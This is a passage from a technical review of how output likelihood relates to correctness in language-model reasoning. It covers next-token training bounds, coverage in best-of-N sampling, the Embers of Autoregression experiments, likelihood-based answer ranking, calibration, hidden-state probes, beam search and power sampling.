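average r of the model's texts ≥ average r of the training distribution − D

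where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions over whole texts differ. Suppose that one of the models that training can choose from matches the text distribution exactly. An earlier result, which Rohatgi and colleagues cite, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / n

where M is the number of candidate models and n is the number of training texts. The length of the texts doesn't appear in this bound. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't in itself make errors accumulate. The guarantee is only relative to the training text, however. If 70 percent of the solutions in the text are right, it promises a little under 70 percent.

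A real network can't represent the distribution of all internet text exactly, a situation Rohatgi and colleagues call misspecification. They prove that next-token training can then produce a much worse model than the best one available. If the best model's squared distance from the true distribution is ε², the trained model's can be around ε² times the length of the text.

Training can favor a model that matches real solutions less closely on almost every question, as an invented example with 200-token solutions shows. Model A matches the text perfectly on 99.9 percent of questions, but on the rest its loss is 1 per token higher than necessary. Its average excess loss is 0.001 × 200 = 0.20 per solution. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere, with an excess loss of 0.0009 per token, or 0.18 per solution. Training favors B because its average loss is lower.

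Rohatgi and colleagues show that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid this growth with length in the worst case, a limit they call the next-token prediction barrier. A known statistical method that compares distributions over whole texts avoids the growth, but it takes far too much computation to be practical. These results establish what can go wrong for some distributions and sets of models, but they don't measure how much accuracy any existing language model loses in this way.

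### What cross-entropy misses about repeated sampling

Cross-entropy can also be a poor predictor of how well a model does when it gets many attempts. Chen, Huang and colleagues study best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N solutions and a checker picks out a correct one if there is one. Correct solutions then need enough probability to turn up among the N samples, but they don't have to be the most probable.

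Chen and colleagues measure this with the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the share of solutions drawn from the text for which p(solution) / q(solution) ≥ N

where p is again the text's distribution and q the model's. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because it counts the solutions that the model makes at least N times too improbable. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can hide how the large values are distributed.

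We can compare two hypothetical models on text in which all solutions are correct. The first gives every correct solution a tenth of its probability in the text. The second matches the text's probabilities on 95 percent of problems, but on the other 5 percent it gives each correct solution only about one 500-millionth (e⁻²⁰) of its probability in the text.

| | Weak everywhere | Strong with gaps |
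|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0% | 5% |
| Success with one sample | 10% | 95% |
| Success with 100 samples | over 99.9% | 95% |

The second model has lower cross-entropy and is much better with one sample, but the first is better with 100 samples and a reliable checker.

Chen and colleagues observed a similar conflict when they trained models on a graph reasoning task. The KL divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did. The version of a model with the lowest cross-entropy can therefore solve fewer problems than another version when both get many attempts at each problem.

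Length makes the difference larger. The KL divergence of a whole solution usually grows with the number of tokens, and a general bound relates it to coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

Suppose a 200-token solution has a KL divergence of 20, or 0.1 per token. This bound then requires about 10⁸⁷ samples to guarantee a coverage value of at most 10 percent. In the graph task, however, best-of-N sampling still worked. The KL divergence grew in proportion to length, but coverage at the end of training didn't depend on length.

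The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* helps explain why repeated sampling can find correct solutions even when they are not the most probable. If one of the available models matches the training text, next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, and the bound on coverage does not depend directly on length. But matching the training text helps little if that text rarely contains correct solutions to the kind of problem in question.

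### When the right answer is improbable text

All these arguments suggest that models favour probable text even when it is wrong. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on tasks where the probability of the text should be irrelevant. One task was decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so each coded message has exactly one correct decoding.

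Their prediction comes from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong output, so the second factor, the output's probability as text, can't change the result. A model with slight uncertainty about the cipher gives some wrong outputs a small positive first factor, and their probability as text then affects the result.

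One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose the model assigns "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.05 if it is "own". If "own" is 1,000 times more probable than "owl" at the end of this sentence, then "own" is still about 56 times more probable after the model takes "bjy" into account. GPT-4 answered "own". Across a set of sentences, each with one word changed to an unlikely one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the more natural sentence more often than the correct one.

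For the main experiments, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They made less probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, and still less probable versions by shuffling the words of those sentences. GPT-4's accuracy depended strongly on which kind of sentence was the correct output:

| Task | Probable output | Improbable output |
|---|---|---|
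| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |

The probability of the input had a weaker effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it got 21 percent of the probable ones right and 11 percent of the improbable ones.

Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 sorted 80 percent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 percent into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. Frequency is a more likely explanation for this gap than the difficulty of reverse order, because accuracy on numbers was similar for ascending (82 percent) and descending order (80 percent), which web text mentions about equally often.

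The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), extended the tests to five models. Output probability had a statistically significant effect in nearly every combination of model and task. One of the largest effects was in swapping each article with the word before it, where GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 2 to 83 percent depending on output probability.

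In most of these tests, the models answered without writing out their reasoning, so the effect may be weaker for reasoning paths than the results suggest. McCoy and colleagues claim that improbable outputs are harder for the models, not impossible. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested shift ciphers with written reasoning, where decoding each letter is a separate step. It argues that models have the weaknesses McCoy and colleagues describe but also show signs of real reasoning.

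In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that was further trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The model's accuracy on the shift cipher task still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable outputs to 92 percent for the most probable. It also used more reasoning tokens on improbable outputs in all four tasks where the researchers varied output probability.

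Task frequency affected o1 much less than it affected earlier models. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9 percent. But the rarer task took far more reasoning tokens, and the accuracy gap between common and rare tasks reappeared on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". Additional training had greatly reduced errors on rare tasks, but output probability still had a clear effect.

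These figures are two years old, and current models are much stronger, so the size of the effect today could be very different. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) studied a related preference in small models in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave two Gemma 3 models and a Llama 3.2 model random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Nothing in a random string favours one shift over another, but all three models gave some shifts much more probability than others. The larger Gemma model strongly preferred one shift, possibly because of the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how accurately the models decode real messages.

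## How well does likelihood separate correct solutions from incorrect ones?

In 2021, OpenAI researchers tested whether likelihood helps to choose among programs that Codex, a language model trained on code, wrote for the HumanEval problems. The largest version solved 28.8 percent of the problems when it wrote one program for each. When it wrote 100 for each, at least one passed the unit tests on 72.3 percent of the problems. A user without unit tests would have to pick one program some other way. Picking the program with the highest length-normalised likelihood beat picking at random by about nine percentage points on average, but picking the one with the highest path likelihood could be slightly worse than random.

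Likelihood therefore gave some information about correctness, but only after correcting for length, and the gain was small compared with what unit tests would have added. When the researchers trained Codex further on correct, self-contained functions, the average gain from ranking rose to 11.6 points.

### Four levels of comparison

Zenn and Geiping tested the relationship much more widely in 2026, using 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. All were small enough to run on one graphics card. Half were base models, and half had further training, for example to follow instructions. The six benchmarks were MATH500, GPQA, HumanEval, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), MedQA (medical exam questions) and IFEval (following instructions, such as a required format).

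The study covers eight decoding methods. Four choose one token at a time: low-temperature sampling, top-k, top-p, and a variant that removes every token below a fixed probability. The other four favor text that is probable as a whole: beam search, drawing N samples and keeping the most probable, and two ways of sampling approximately from the power distribution, which raises each whole path's probability to a power above 1 and rescales.

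Zenn and Geiping found that how well likelihood separates correct solutions from incorrect ones depends on whether one compares different questions in a dataset, different settings of one method, different methods, or repeated answers to a single question.

Across the questions in a dataset, more probable answers were usually right more often. For each model, benchmark and decoding method, Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers by log-probability into ten equal groups, then correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlation was almost perfect on MATH500, weaker but positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU, and negative on IFEval. The models with further training had mostly positive correlations, even on IFEval. The choice of decoding method made little difference. Length normalisation also made little difference when they correlated ranks.

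Grouping answers makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single answers. If accuracy rose evenly from 50 percent in the least probable group to 59 percent in the most probable, the correlation across the ten groups could be 1, but likelihood would still be nearly useless for telling a right answer from a wrong one. When Zenn and Geiping correlated single answers instead of groups, they found the same pattern with less extreme correlations.

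The correlation also tended to be stronger on tasks where a model was more accurate, so likelihood is least informative where the model makes the most mistakes and a user would most need it.

Changing a method's settings can make its output more probable. Lowering the temperature usually does this, and so does drawing 32 samples instead of 8 and keeping the most probable. Accuracy rose along with likelihood in roughly half of the cases and fell in the other half. No pattern held for all models and benchmarks, so a user can't tune a method by choosing the setting with the most probable output.

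Zenn and Geiping compared methods against a baseline of sampling at a temperature of 0.25. Many methods produced more probable and more accurate text than the baseline, especially on MATH500. On the other benchmarks, more probable text was often less accurate, and some methods did better with less probable text. No method reliably beat the baseline on all benchmarks, even though Zenn and Geiping used the setting that had turned out most accurate for each method.

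In the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, Zenn and Geiping write that power sampling often gives text that is both more likely and more correct than low-temperature sampling does. But in the full paper they conclude only that it reliably finds more likely text, which is not always more correct.

Only the last level matters for choosing between several solutions to the same problem. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.25 and computed a rank correlation between likelihood and correctness for each question separately. These correlations were spread evenly around zero. Their average was clearly positive only on MATH500.

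The correlation averaged zero across questions, but on some questions the right answers were more probable, and on others the wrong ones were. Some of this spread is noise, since chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.18 in either direction with 32 answers. The correlation tended to be higher on questions that the model usually got right, but with a lot of overlap. A user who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether likelihood favors the right answers or the wrong ones, which may be why weighting votes by likelihood mostly did worse than a plain majority vote.

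### How both results can be true

A model's answers to easy questions tend to be more predictable and more often correct than its answers to hard ones. Difficulty alone can therefore make likelihood and correctness rise together across a dataset, but not among answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant.

Suppose a model answers three questions five times each, with these invented log-probabilities:

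| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −18, −20, −24, −26 | −22 |
| Medium | −48, −50, −52 | −46, −54 |
| Hard | −82 | −78, −80, −84, −86 |

Over all 15 answers, the right ones have an average log-probability of −40 and the wrong ones −64. Accepting only answers with a log-probability above −35 would give right answers four times out of five. But within each row, the right and wrong answers have the same average (−22, −50 and −82). Picking the most probable answer to each question gives one right answer out of three, while a random pick would be right 53 percent of the time.

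Likelihood can therefore help in deciding which of 500 answered questions to check by hand, but it is much less useful for choosing among ten answers to one hard question.

The result for single questions covers only those that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, since a correlation needs both kinds of answer. The samples were also drawn at a temperature of 0.25, which makes them less varied than ordinary ones, and more varied samples could give a different result. Zenn and Geiping capped responses at 3,072 tokens and switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning. With it on, the models often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. The strongest current models are far larger and reason at length, so these figures may not apply to them.

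### Why PiCSAR reports gains

PiCSAR, the method of Leang and colleagues, draws several solutions to a question and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. They report that this improved accuracy in most of their tests. It would do no better than a random pick if likelihood and correctness were unrelated among answers to the same question. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. A single solution from DS-Distill-Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model trained to reason at length, was correct 49.4 percent of the time on average, and accuracy rose to 61.1 percent when PiCSAR chose among six solutions.

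Some of the evidence for PiCSAR comes from comparisons across questions. Leang and colleagues divided Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to MATH500 by whether the log-probabilities of the reasoning and of the final answer were above or below their medians. The solutions were right 71.7 percent of the time when both were high, compared with 31.6 percent when both were low. This comparison pools solutions to different problems, so easy problems could produce the difference, as in the table above. The accuracy of the solutions that PiCSAR selects is better evidence, because PiCSAR chooses among solutions to the same question.

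The choice of task explains part of the disagreement. MATH500 is the only benchmark where Zenn and Geiping also found a positive average correlation within questions, so gains there are consistent with both studies. Those gains can be small, as with Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning, which appears in both studies and scored 73.4 percent with greedy decoding and 73.7 percent with PiCSAR.

PiCSAR's score also includes a separate term for the final answer, which Zenn and Geiping didn't use. On MATH500 this term contributes little. Leang and colleagues tested five models without extended reasoning, and ranking by the likelihood of the reasoning alone came within 0.7 points of the full score for all of them. On GPQA Diamond, adding the reasoning's likelihood to the answer term made the choice worse for three of the five. With Qwen3-32B, the answer term alone reached 51.9 percent and the full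 score 46.9 percent.

Leang and colleagues also computed the answer term with other models, including much smaller ones, and accuracy stayed about the same. They take this as a sign that the term measures how well the answer follows from the reasoning, not just a quirk of one model. But where the term contributes little, changing the model that computes it would make little difference anyway.

Length probably accounts for much of the rest, at least in models that reason at length. These are the accuracies, in percent, when different scores choose among six solutions:

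| Benchmark and model | Average solution | Likelihood of reasoning | The same, length-normalised | Answer term | PiCSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, DS-Distill-Llama-3-8B | 38.0 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 42.2 | 47.8 |
| AIME 2024, DS-Distill-Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.4 | 57.8 | 54.4 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 75.4 | 80.0 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 81.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, DS-Distill-Llama-3-8B | 42.9 | 47.0 | 41.4 | 49.0 | 47.3 |
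| GPQA Diamond, DS-Distill-Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 53.2 | 52.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 58.6 | 56.2 | 60.6 | 59.4 |

Selecting solutions by the likelihood of their reasoning does better than an average solution in every row, but with length normalisation it does worse in four of the six. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from favouring short solutions, which tend to be more accurate in models of this kind. The AIME figures are rough, since a single problem is worth more than three points, but the GPQA rows show the same pattern.

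PiCSAR's ranking follows solution length closely. The Llama-3.1-8B solutions it ranked highest averaged 16 sentences and were correct 53.3 percent of the time, while those it ranked lowest averaged 65 sentences and were correct 44.2 percent.

Leang and colleagues argue that a penalty on length doesn't explain their gains, because correct solutions are more direct and a version of PiCSAR that length-normalises the reasoning term does about as well. But normalisation averages the reasoning term over its tokens, and this average may differ by only a few hundredths between two solutions. The answer term isn't averaged, so it can differ by much more. The normalised version therefore probably ranks solutions mostly by the answer term, so its success is weak evidence that the reasoning's likelihood helps for reasons other than length.

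### Calibration

A score separates right answers from wrong ones if the right ones tend to score higher. Calibration is a different requirement. A model that gives every answer a probability of 0.6 and is right 60 percent of the time is calibrated, but its probabilities don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model instead gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, its probabilities separate them perfectly, but it is badly overconfident about the wrong ones.

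The likelihood of a long path can't be calibrated, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) examined answer probabilities instead in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group's answer was right.

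They ran more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. Two of the datasets were mathematical (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct), and two consisted of factual questions. The results depended on how a model was trained and on whether it wrote out its reasoning:

| | Direct answer | Written-out reasoning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Well calibrated | Underconfident |
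| Models with further training | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated when they answered directly. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its confidence can be correspondingly low.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training loss. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on a group of questions but right on only 60 percent of them. Cross-entropy is lowest when probabilities match observed frequencies, so lowering the confidence to 60 percent would reduce the loss. The model could do this by slightly lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can reduce its loss. They then assume that next-token training makes the adjustments that are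 easy to learn.

An adjustment is easy only if the model can predict how likely it is to reach each answer, because the probabilities have to change from the first token onwards. A model can plausibly do this for "What is the capital of France?", but it usually can't predict its own answer to a long calculation before doing the work. Written-out reasoning therefore breaks calibration because it leads to answers that the model couldn't have given immediately, which is also why it is useful.

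This part of the argument is a conjecture, but Nakkiran and colleagues tested it. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from a GSM8K question alone. The models and response styles for which the add-ons predicted well were also better calibrated.

Base models are underconfident when they write out their reasoning, but this is fairly harmless. If 30 of 50 solutions to the duck problem end in $18 and the other 20 are scattered over many wrong answers, the model's confidence in $18 is only 60 percent. On GSM8K, the most common answer in such cases was almost always right. This fits the hypothesis of Wang, Wei and colleagues that correct paths agree with each other more often than incorrect ones do. The result also means that a low answer probability after written reasoning doesn't necessarily suggest that the answer is wrong.

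Further training doesn't always damage calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral-7B model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than a third version, which also had direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses). The first two were trained by minimising cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities. A method that rewards only good answers can favour giving the best guess every time, like the forecaster who always predicts heads for the biased coin.

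This doesn't necessarily contradict Zenn and Geiping, who found more consistently positive correlations in models with further training than in base models. Their result surprised them because researchers usually consider base models better calibrated. But an overconfident model can still give its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Also, one study uses the likelihood of a single path, while the other uses the probability of an answer.

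### Probes of internal states

A model's output probabilities may not contain all the information it has about whether a solution is correct. As a neural network processes text, each of its layers computes hidden states, which are long lists of numbers. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that estimates some property of the text from these numbers. In one kind of test, probes can pick out a correct program much better than likelihood does, but they have no clear advantage when a model ranks its own solutions.

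*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) starts with an example in which likelihood fails to identify the correct program. The task is to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. CodeLlama-7B gave a higher probability to a program that checks the odd positions than to a correct one.

To build a probe, they ran a model on pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect. They subtracted one program's hidden states from the other's and found the direction in which these differences varied most. They did this for every layer and kept the one whose direction best distinguished correct from incorrect programs on separate tasks. A new program's score is the position of its hidden states along this direction. Fitting takes a few seconds and a small number of tasks (15 for HumanEval).

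In the main test, four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, had to pick the one correct program out of four. The tasks came from HumanEval and from BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark that relies more on software libraries. Random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

| Benchmark | Length-normalised likelihood | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 21–37% | 41–61% |
| BigCodeBench | 5–6% | 50–56% |

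Asking the models to rate the programs in words gave erratic results, from 7 to 41 percent on HumanEval.

Likelihood did far worse than chance on BigCodeBench, which suggests that it reflected something other than correctness. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while the incorrect ones came from other language models. A model may assign higher likelihood to code from other language models, whether or not the code works.

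The probe may have had the opposite advantage. Its examples also paired reference solutions with failed attempts by language models, so it could have learned partly to detect who wrote a program. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted other probes to pairs of programs written by the same language model. Accuracy on BigCodeBench fell to between 12 and 33 percent, although these probes had only five tasks to learn from. On HumanEval, the same probes did slightly better than the original ones for two of the four models, so authorship can't be the whole explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues leave open whether the probes detect a program's logic or more superficial patterns.

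A second test avoids this problem, because each model ranked ten programs that it had written itself. These are the shares of 121 HumanEval tasks for which the top-ranked program was correct:

| Model | Random choice | Length-normalised likelihood | Probe fitted on HumanEval | Probe fitted on one model's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 38.0% | 33.9% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.5% | 80.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
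| CodeLlama | 35.5% | 39.7% | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| OpenCoder | 76.9% | 76.0% | 63.6% | 80.2% |

Likelihood helped Qwen2.5-Coder a great deal, made little difference for OpenCoder, and did worse than random choice for Mistral. The probes did better than likelihood for some models and worse for others, and their results depended on the examples used to fit them. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a probe fitted on a third set of programming tasks scored only 28.1 percent.

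Few of the differences between ranking methods were statistically significant. On BigCodeBench, every method put a correct program first in fewer than 9 percent of the tasks. Even the best result on HumanEval had little practical benefit, because Qwen2.5-Coder also solved 85.1 percent of the tasks with a single program sampled at a temperature of 0.2 and no ranking.

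## Does favouring more probable paths produce more correct answers?

Likelihood can also be used during generation to steer a model toward more probable solutions. This often raises accuracy on competition mathematics but helps much less on science questions. Searching for the single most probable path can even lower accuracy.

### Beam search

Beam search is the most direct way to look for the most probable path. In their 2022 paper on self-consistency, Wang, Wei and colleagues tried it with UL2-20B, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five answer options each. The model got 23.6 percent right with one beam but only 16.1 percent with ten, less than the 20 percent expected from random guessing. Mistral-7B also did worse on GSM8K when Wang and Zhou used ten beams.

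Zenn and Geiping cite machine translation studies from 2017 and 2018 in which translations got worse as the beam got wider, and other work in which beam search produced repetitive text. In their own experiments, beam search consistently found less probable text than low-temperature sampling did. They suspect this is because the software normalises for length, and so searches for something other than the most probable path. A bad result from beam search is therefore not always evidence about the most probable path.

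### The power distribution

The power distribution favours probable paths without going all the way to the top one. With an exponent α above 1, it gives each path the probability

p_α(path) = p(path)^α / Σ p(path′)^α

The sum runs over all possible paths. With α = 1, this is the model's own distribution. As α grows, the probability concentrates on the most probable path, an effect often called sharpening. For example, if the model makes one path twice as probable as another, α = 4 makes it 16 times as probable.

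Sampling at a temperature of 1/α applies the exponent α to one token at a time, before the model has written the rest of the path. Karan and Du describe it as a common misconception that this is equivalent to sampling whole paths in proportion to their probability raised to the power α.

The two-branch tree from the duck and bike problems shows the difference. Path A has a likelihood of 0.40, and the three paths through B have 0.20 each. With an exponent of 2, the two methods give the first steps these weights:

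| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distribution | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.12 | 57% |
| Low temperature | 0.40² = 0.16 | (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20)² = 0.36 | 31% |

The power distribution raises the probability of each path to a power and then adds the results, whereas low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities first and then raises the total to that power. The model gives A a probability of 40 percent. With an exponent of 4, the power distribution increases this to 84 percent, and low temperature reduces it to 16 percent.

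Neither the power distribution nor low temperature is better in general at producing correct answers. In the bike problem, A leads to the right answer, so the power distribution raises the chance of a correct answer from 40 to 57 percent, and low temperature lowers it to 31 percent. In the duck problem, A leads to the wrong answer, so the power distribution lowers the chance from 60 to 43 percent, and low temperature raises it to 69 percent.

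Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that the two methods differ by one factor per token. To get the power distribution, multiply each low-temperature weight by

ζ = Σ p(continuation | text so far)^α

where the sum runs over everything the model could write after that token. In the tree, A has a single certain continuation, so its factor is 1. B has three continuations with a probability of 1/3 each, so its factor is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, which turns 0.36 into 0.12. The factor penalises any step after which the model's text is hard to predict. This could be because the model is lost, but it could also be because there are several good ways to finish, as in the duck problem.

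### How to sample from it

Nobody can compute the sum over all paths, so exact sampling is out of reach. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two paths. The sum cancels out of this ratio. Their sampler works as follows:

1. Write the first 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it, at the same temperature.
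3. Replace the old text with the new one with probability

   min(1, [p(new) / p(old)]^α × q(old) / q(new))

   and otherwise keep the old text. Here q(new) is the probability that the rewriting produces the new text from the old one, and q(old) is the probability of the reverse.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, add another 192 tokens and do ten more rounds on the longer text. Continue until the solution is complete or reaches 3,072 tokens.

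The formula includes the q terms because the rewriting already produces some texts more often than others. In the tree example, suppose that the exponent is 2 and the sampler always rewrites from the first step at a temperature of 1. Then q is the path likelihood. If the current path goes through B and the rewriting produces A, the formula gives (0.40/0.20)² × 0.20/0.40 = 2, so the sampler always accepts the new path. If the current path goes through A and the rewriting produces B, it gives (0.20/0.40)² × 0.40/0.20 = 0.5, so the sampler accepts the new path half the time.

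From B, the sampler therefore moves to A in 40 percent of rounds. From A, it moves to B in 30 percent, because the rewriting produces a path through B 60 percent of the time and half of these moves succeed. These moves balance when the sampler spends 4/7 of its time on A, which is the 57 percent that the power distribution requires. The sampler reaches this balance only in the long run, and Karan and Du warn that for long texts the number of rounds needed could grow exponentially. They add text in blocks partly to reduce this problem.

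The method takes a lot of computation because each round rewrites, on average, half of the text so far. For a solution of T tokens, Karan and Du estimate that the sampler generates about 10T / (4 × 192) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Their solutions to MATH500 problems averaged 679 tokens, which gives a factor of 8.84. The factor grows in proportion to length, so for a solution ten times as long, the sampler would generate about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

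### What Karan and Du found

In October 2025, Karan and Du compared four ways of getting a single answer. The last row of the table is the same model after reinforcement learning on problems from MATH, with ordinary use of the trained model. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained on a lot of mathematics:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
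| Low temperature (0.25) | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling (α = 4) | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and did better on programming, without any training or answer key. But low-temperature sampling accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH500, without extra computation. Power sampling added the other 5.8 points and used about nine times as many tokens. On GPQA Diamond, it got 77 of the 198 questions right, compared with 70 for low-temperature sampling.

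Power sampling's largest lead over reinforcement learning was 59.8 points, for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval. That figure is misleading because reinforcement learning on mathematics had made the model worse at programming, lowering its score from 21.3 to 13.4 percent. Power sampling scored 73.2 percent, and low-temperature sampling scored 58.5 percent.

An exponent of 4 gave the best accuracy on MATH500, though any value from 2 upwards did about as well. As the exponent approaches infinity, the sampler accepts only rewrites that raise the likelihood. Karan and Du point out that maximising likelihood in this way isn't necessarily best for reasoning, even though more probable solutions were more often correct in their data.

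Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, reran Karan and Du's sampler on five models, averaging over eight runs. It scored 2.2 to 5.1 points higher than low-temperature sampling on MATH500 and 2.1 to 4.0 points higher on HumanEval. On GPQA Diamond, it was slightly worse than low-temperature sampling for four of the models and 1.2 points better for the fifth. Ji and colleagues found it clearly worse on GPQA Diamond for DeepSeek-Math-7B, at 34.5 percent against 43.0. So the gains in mathematics and programming have been replicated, but the gain on science questions seems specific to a few models.

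Low temperature doesn't always help either. When Ji and colleagues tested a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 49.2 to 41.2 percent at low temperature, while power sampling left it almost unchanged at 49.4 percent.

### When a higher exponent helps

There is an exact condition for when sharpening improves accuracy on a given question. Let P(α) be the probability that a path drawn from the power distribution is correct:

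P(α) = (sum of p^α over correct paths) / (sum of p^α over all paths)

The derivative of p^α with respect to α is p^α ln p. Applying the quotient rule to P then gives

dP/dα = E[c × ln p] − E[c] × E[ln p] = Cov(c, ln p)

where c is 1 for a correct path and 0 for a wrong one, and the averages E are over the power distribution at the current α. The right-hand side is the covariance between correctness and log-likelihood. A slightly higher exponent therefore raises the chance of a correct answer exactly when correct paths to that question tend to be the more probable ones.

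Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, rewrite the covariance in a form that is easier to interpret:

dP/dα = P × (1 − P) × (average ln p of correct paths − average ln p of wrong paths)

The factor P(1 − P) is largest when the model is right half the time and close to zero when it is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In the bike problem at α = 1, the derivative is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.69, or about 0.17. Raising α from 1 to 1.1 therefore adds about 1.7 percentage points to the probability of a correct answer. In the duck problem, it reduces that probability by the same amount.

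The covariance can change sign as α grows, which is one possible reason why a moderate exponent works best. Suppose a model has two correct paths with a likelihood of 0.20 each, one wrong path with 0.25, and 35 other wrong paths with 0.01 each:

| Exponent α | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 8 | 25% |
| ∞ | 0% |

A small increase in α mostly removes the 35 rare mistakes, but a large one concentrates the probability on the most common mistake. Xiao and colleagues prove that for very large exponents, only the most probable correct path and the most probable wrong path matter.

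They also used Karan and Du's sampler on 20 MATH500 questions to measure how much the best exponent varies between questions. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on one question was highest at an exponent of 16, while the model already answered another perfectly at 2. Three others did best at values in between. Compared with choosing the best of five exponents for each question, using 2 for all of them lowered accuracy by 13 points on average, and using 4 lowered it by 17. These losses are probably overestimates, because picking the highest of five noisy measurements exaggerates the accuracy of the best exponent.

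A user can't compute the covariance without knowing which answers are right, so Xiao and colleagues use agreement between answers in place of correctness. Their method draws a batch of solutions and checks whether the more probable ones also give the more common answers. It raises the exponent if they do and lowers it if they don't. The method therefore adjusts the exponent in the wrong direction whenever the common answer is wrong and correct solutions follow the opposite pattern.

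Their method reached 81.4 percent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but that is the accuracy of a majority vote, not of a single sample. Ji and colleagues got 78.9 percent from the same model with a majority vote among 16 solutions and no power sampling, so much of the improvement over Karan and Du's 74.8 percent could come from voting.

The identity fits some of the measurements better than others. Zenn and Geiping found that, among answers to the same question, likelihood and correctness had a clearly positive average correlation only on MATH500. This agrees with the gains there and the weak results on GPQA, but the gains on HumanEval are harder to explain. The comparison is also inexact, because they measured the correlations at low temperature rather than under the power distribution.

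Zenn and Geiping derive the same identity for any measurable property of a solution, not just correctness. A higher exponent raises the average of every property that correlates positively with likelihood. If shorter solutions are more probable, sharpening makes solutions shorter, whether or not that makes them more accurate.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

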